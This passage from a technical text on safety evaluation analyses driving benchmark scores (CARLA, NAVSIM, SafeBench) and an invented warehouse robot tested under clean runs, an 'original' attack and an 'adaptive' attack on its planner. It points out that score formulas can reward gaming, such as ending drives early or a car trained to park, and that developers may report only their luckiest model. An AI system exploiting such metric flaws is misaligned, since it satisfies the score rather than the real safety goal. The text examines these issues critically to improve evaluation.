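The two robots are equal at $w=2$. The undefended robot does better if $w$ is smaller, and the defended robot does better if it is larger. So the checker is worth having in clean runs if avoiding one run with a violation is worth more than two deliveries. The evaluator can publish this crossover without choosing a weight. Under the original attack, the defended robot does better for any weight of zero or more.

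A product of penalties multiplies the credit for a run by a factor below 1 for each thing that went wrong. It makes most sense when one failure should cancel all other credit, as when a smooth ride ends in a crash. The safe success rate is a simple example, because a violation multiplies the credit for a delivery by zero. By that measure, the undefended robot scores highest on the clean runs, at 88% compared with at most 85% for the others.

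That result occurs because the penalty, though severe, can cancel only the credit for the run in which the violation happens. When the evaluator averages over runs, a violation therefore removes at most the credit for one delivery, so the average behaves like a weighted sum with $w$ no higher than 1.

### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. The current formula, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, multiplies the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by a penalty:

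$$\text{driving score}=R\times\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$. The coefficient $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting another vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

Suppose a car completes its route and breaks no rules. It scores 100. If it completes the route but causes a collision with another vehicle, it scores $100/1.7=58.8$.

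The previous formula, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The same drive would have scored 60 under that formula, so the change makes little difference after one collision, but it makes a large difference after several. The table shows a hypothetical car that hits a vehicle after each fifth of its route.

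| Route completed | Collisions so far | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Under the old formula, this car scored highest by stopping after 40% of the route. Participants noticed and began ending their drives early. CARLA introduced the new formula in March 2025 to prevent this, and warned against comparing old scores with new ones.

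The revision removes the reward for stopping when infractions occur at a steady rate. It still rewards stopping when the danger is in one place, but that is what a safe car should do. For example, a car with no infractions after 90% of its route scores about 90 if it stops there and 50 if it continues and hits a pedestrian.

Other distortions remain. Hitting a pedestrian lowers the score by 50 points on an otherwise perfect drive but by only 4 on a drive with five vehicle collisions. Driving too slowly can add up to 0.4 to the penalty for each quarter of the route. A car that drives too slowly the whole way could therefore score $100/2.6=38.5$, less than the 50 for a car that keeps up with traffic but hits a pedestrian.

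### NAVSIM's planner scores

NAVSIM tests driving planners on recorded scenes. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simplified simulation works out what would happen if the car followed it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its original score, PDMS, as

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

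NC drops to 0 or ½ if the planner causes a collision, and DAC drops to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress.

In the invented drive, the four seconds around the collision would have scored 95.8 out of 100 if the car had avoided the other vehicle, made 90% of the possible progress and passed the other checks. Because the car collided, NC is 0, which makes the whole score 0. A near miss with the same progress that failed only the time-to-collision check would have scored 54.2.

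A benchmark result is an average over many scenes, which greatly weakens the penalty for a collision. A planner that causes a collision in 1% of scenes and scores 95.8 in the rest loses about one point, the same as if it made 2.3 percentage points less progress in every scene.

The extended score, EPDMS, adds terms for driving direction and traffic lights to the product, and terms for lane keeping and smoothness to the weighted average. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) also added a filter that waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in that scene. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, or for an error in the data labels. But the filter also covers the collision term, so if a labelling error makes the human driver appear to have crashed, a planner that causes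 a crash in that scene receives no collision penalty. Evaluators should report how many penalties the filter waived.

Two EPDMS results may not be comparable. Cao and colleagues multiply the score for the original scene by the average score for computer-generated follow-up scenes, which test whether the planner can recover from its own deviations. A planner that scores 96.9 on the original scene and averages 80 on the follow-up scenes would get 77.5. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) notes that one of the standard test sets uses only the original scene. Scored that way, the planner in this example would get 96.9.

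Published weights also differ. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the same weights as Cao and colleagues, which add up to 16, while *WAM Flow* (2026) lists weights that add up to 22, with more weight on lane keeping. A path that made 90% of the possible progress and failed only on lane keeping would score 84.4 with the first set and 75.0 with the second. The difference may be an error in the write-up, but a reader who recalculates a score needs to know which weights to use.

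NAVSIM's scores track results from closed-loop driving fairly well. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that PDMS tracked those results better than an earlier open-loop score did. Cao and colleagues compared the extended score with a closed-loop simulator for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89 when the score included follow-up scenes and 0.83 when it didn't. Their comparison didn't test the full score, because the simulator couldn't measure three of its nine terms.

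Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision term, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute this to overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise. That explanation doesn't fit the data well, because two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM finished above it on Bench2Drive, and the version of the Bench2Drive score used here doesn't count slow driving.

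They also found that progress predicted the closed-loop score better than the collision term did (0.83 against 0.45). With eight planners, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The closed-loop score also rewards completing the route, so the finding doesn't show that collisions matter less for safety.

### SafeBench's weighted score

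*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) uses a weighted sum of ten measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The collision rate has five times the weight of each of the other three safety measures. Relative to one of those three, each of the three measures of route completion has half the weight, and each of the three measures of smooth and orderly driving has a fifth. The collision rate therefore makes up $5/10.1$, or 49.5%, of the total weight.

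If the invented drive scored 90 out of 100 without the collision, it would score 40.5 with it. The collision takes off 49.5 points however well the car otherwise drove, which makes the score easy to interpret, but good marks elsewhere can compensate for it. A car that crashed in every scenario but was otherwise perfect would score 50.5, more than a car that never crashed but did as badly as possible on everything else.

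The next table adds a parked car that nobody hits. Scores of 0 to 1 appear on a scale of 0 to 100, except for CARLA's.

| Score | Invented drive, no collision | Same drive, one collision | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.1 | 100 | 58.8 | 0 |
| CARLA 2.0 | 100 | 60.0 | 0 |
| NAVSIM, original | 95.8 | 0 | 58.3 |
| NAVSIM, extended, original scene only | 96.9 | 0 | 68.8 |
| SafeBench | 90.0 | 40.5 | At least 85 |

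The parked car would outscore every learning agent in the SafeBench study's main comparison, where the highest score was 83.3 in ordinary scenarios and 62.2 in dangerous ones. None of those agents parked, but training a car to maximise this score might well produce one that does.

The published results also show that a total score can hide a fault. An agent trained with PPO had the lowest collision rate and the highest overall score in the dangerous scenarios, but it ran red lights and stop signs more often than the others. SAC, another learning algorithm, scored highest in ordinary scenarios and lowest in dangerous ones, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between the two. SAC's low score may be partly because one of their methods for creating dangerous scenarios searched for ones that made a stand-in SAC agent fail. SAC also came last by only 0.001, and the table has no error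 bars.

### Why clean and attacked runs need separate results

Across both halves of the warehouse test, the undefended robot had a violation in 120 of 800 runs, or 15%. That is the rate for a warehouse where half of the runs are attacked.

Any average of clean and attacked results assumes an attack frequency. If $q$ is the share of runs under the original attack, the defended robot's overall score is higher when

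$$w>\frac{7-15q}{3.5+12.5q}$$

The table shows this crossover for several frequencies. In the last column, the attacker uses the adaptive attack against the defended robot and the original attack against the undefended one.

| Share of runs under attack | Crossover, original attack | Crossover, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
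| 50% | Defended robot wins at any weight | 0.5 |

At a weight of 1, the defended robot is better only if the original attack occurs in more than about 13% of runs. The operator can't learn from the test whether attacks will be that frequent. The frequency at the warehouse could also change, since news of an effective attack could encourage more people to try it. The evaluators should therefore publish both results and, if they want to help with the decision, the attack frequency above which the defended robot is better.

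### What 400 runs can show about a rare event

A robot that had no violations in 400 runs could still have some in normal use. If its true violation rate were 0.75%, 400 independent runs would have a 5% chance of containing none:

$$(1-0.0075)^{400}\approx0.05$$

If a robot completes 400 runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000.

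The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 400 situations were 40 layouts with ten small variations each, and every layout either always or never led to a violation. The test would then contain only 40 independent trials, and seeing no violations would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 7.2%.

When there are some violations, a Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. It works better for rare events than the textbook formula, whose lower end can fall below zero. For $x$ events in $n$ runs, with $\hat p=x/n$ and $z=1.96$ for 95%, it is

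$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The undefended robot had a violation in 20 clean runs, which gives an interval of about 3.3–7.6% for its true violation rate. The defended robot had a violation in 6, which gives an interval of about 0.7–3.2%. The defended robot's observed rate of 1.5% is below the limit of 8 runs, or 2%, but its true rate may not be.

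The limit of 8 violations in 400 runs is fairly lenient. A robot with a true violation rate of exactly 2% would pass about 59% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about 15% of the time. If the evaluators wanted at most a 5% chance of passing a robot with a true rate of 2%, they would have to lower the limit to 3.

Wang and colleagues recommend publishing raw counts and denominators with the intervals, broken down by hazard. For distances and delays, they recommend showing the whole distribution and the worst values. A score such as 83.5 can't replace these, because it doesn't show how many people the robot came too close to.

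### Comparing two versions in the same situations

The defended and undefended robots faced the same 400 situations, so the evaluators can compare their results situation by situation. Here are invented results for the clean runs.

| | No violation with the checker | Violation with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| No violation without the checker | 378 | 2 |
| Violation without the checker | 16 | 4 |

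In 382 situations the result was the same both times, so only the other 18 show a difference between the versions. If the checker had no effect, each of the 18 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would be about 0.13%, so the checker almost certainly reduced violations. (This is McNemar's test.)

The reduction is 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 5.6. If the evaluators ignored the pairing, the interval would be 1.1 to 5.9. Pairing narrows the interval more when both versions tend to fail in the same situations.

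Suppose also that in 38 situations the robot delivered only without the checker, and in 10 it delivered only with it. The interval for the 7-point loss in success rate is then 3.7 to 10.3 points. These ranges make the crossover at $w=2$ a rough estimate. It would be 0.8 if the loss were 4 points and the reduction in violations were 5 points, and 5 if the loss were 10 points and the reduction were 2.

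### Retrained models and the worst of many attacks

All these intervals apply to one trained robot. Retraining the same world model with a different random seed may produce a robot that behaves quite differently. Suppose the developer trains five copies, which have violations in 20, 9, 31, 14 and 26 of 400 clean runs. The average is 5%, but the standard deviation of the counts is about twice what chance would produce if all five copies had the same true rate.

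Pooling the five copies' results as 100 violations in 2,000 runs gives an interval of 4.1–6.0%, which is too narrow for a claim about the training method. That claim needs the wider interval of about 2.3–7.8%, which comes from treating each copy as one observation when there are only five. For a claim about the copy in the warehouse, the developer needs only that copy's results, but must repeat the test after retraining it. A developer who trains five copies and publishes only the one with 9 violations should say so and test it again, because its low count may be partly luck.

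Luck also matters when evaluators apply a pass-fail limit to each of several attacks, but in this case it counts against the robot. Suppose the limit is 20 violations in 400 runs per attack, and the robot's true violation rate is 4% under each of ten attacks. The robot would average 16 violations per attack, which is within the limit, but it has about a 74% chance of exceeding the limit under at least one attack if the results vary independently.

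The verdict should still depend on the most harmful attack, since a real attacker would choose it, but the evaluators should apply the limit to that attack's results in new runs.

### The verdict on the warehouse robot

The following table gives the invented results for all five conditions, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

| 400 runs each | Boxes delivered | Runs with a violation | Limits on the card |
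|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 368, or 92% (88.9–94.3%) | 20, or 5% (3.3–7.6%) | Meets 360 deliveries, exceeds 8 violations |
| Clean, checker active | 340, or 85% (81.2–88.2%) | 6, or 1.5% (0.7–3.2%) | Misses 360 deliveries, meets 8 violations |
| Attacked, no defence | 240, or 60% (55.1–64.7%) | 100, or 25% (21.0–29.5%) | Exceeds 20 violations |
| Attacked, checker active | 272, or 68% (63.3–72.4%) | 36, or 9% (6.6–12.2%) | Exceeds 20 violations |
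| Adaptive attack, checker active | 248, or 62% (57.2–66.6%) | 72, or 18% (14.5–22.1%) | Exceeds 20 violations |

The rest of the results concern the planner and the checker. The checker's error rates come from its silent verdicts, which the evaluators didn't collect under the adaptive attack.

| Measure | Clean | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations where the planner had rejected a safe route | 14 of 20 | Not measured | Not measured |
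| Unsafe share of approvals | 4 of 365, or 1.1% (0.4–2.8%) | 30 of 270, or 11.1% (7.9–15.4%) | Not measured |
| Unsafe runs the checker missed | 4 of 20, or 20% (8–42%) | 30 of 100, or 30% (22–40%) | Not measured |
| Safe runs the checker flagged | 19 of 380, or 5% (3.2–7.7%) | 60 of 300, or 20% (15.9–24.9%) | Not measured |
| Recovery of deliveries | – | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Recovery of violations | – | 0.80 | 0.35 |

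Neither version of the robot meets the limits on the card. The undefended robot delivers enough boxes but has too many violations, with or without an attacker. The defended robot stays within the violation limit in clean runs but delivers too few boxes, and it exceeds that limit under both attacks. These failures are unlikely to be due to chance, because in each case the whole interval is on the wrong side of the limit.

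The defended robot meets only one safety limit, and that result is less certain. It had 6 violations in clean runs, within the limit of 8, but its true violation rate could be as high as 3.2%. More clean runs could settle whether it meets this limit, but the verdict wouldn't change because the robot would still fail the others.

If an operator had to choose between the two versions as they are, the version with the checker would be better under attack. It would also be better in clean runs for anyone who values avoiding a violation more than about two deliveries. But both versions failed the test, and by the card's limits neither should work among people yet.
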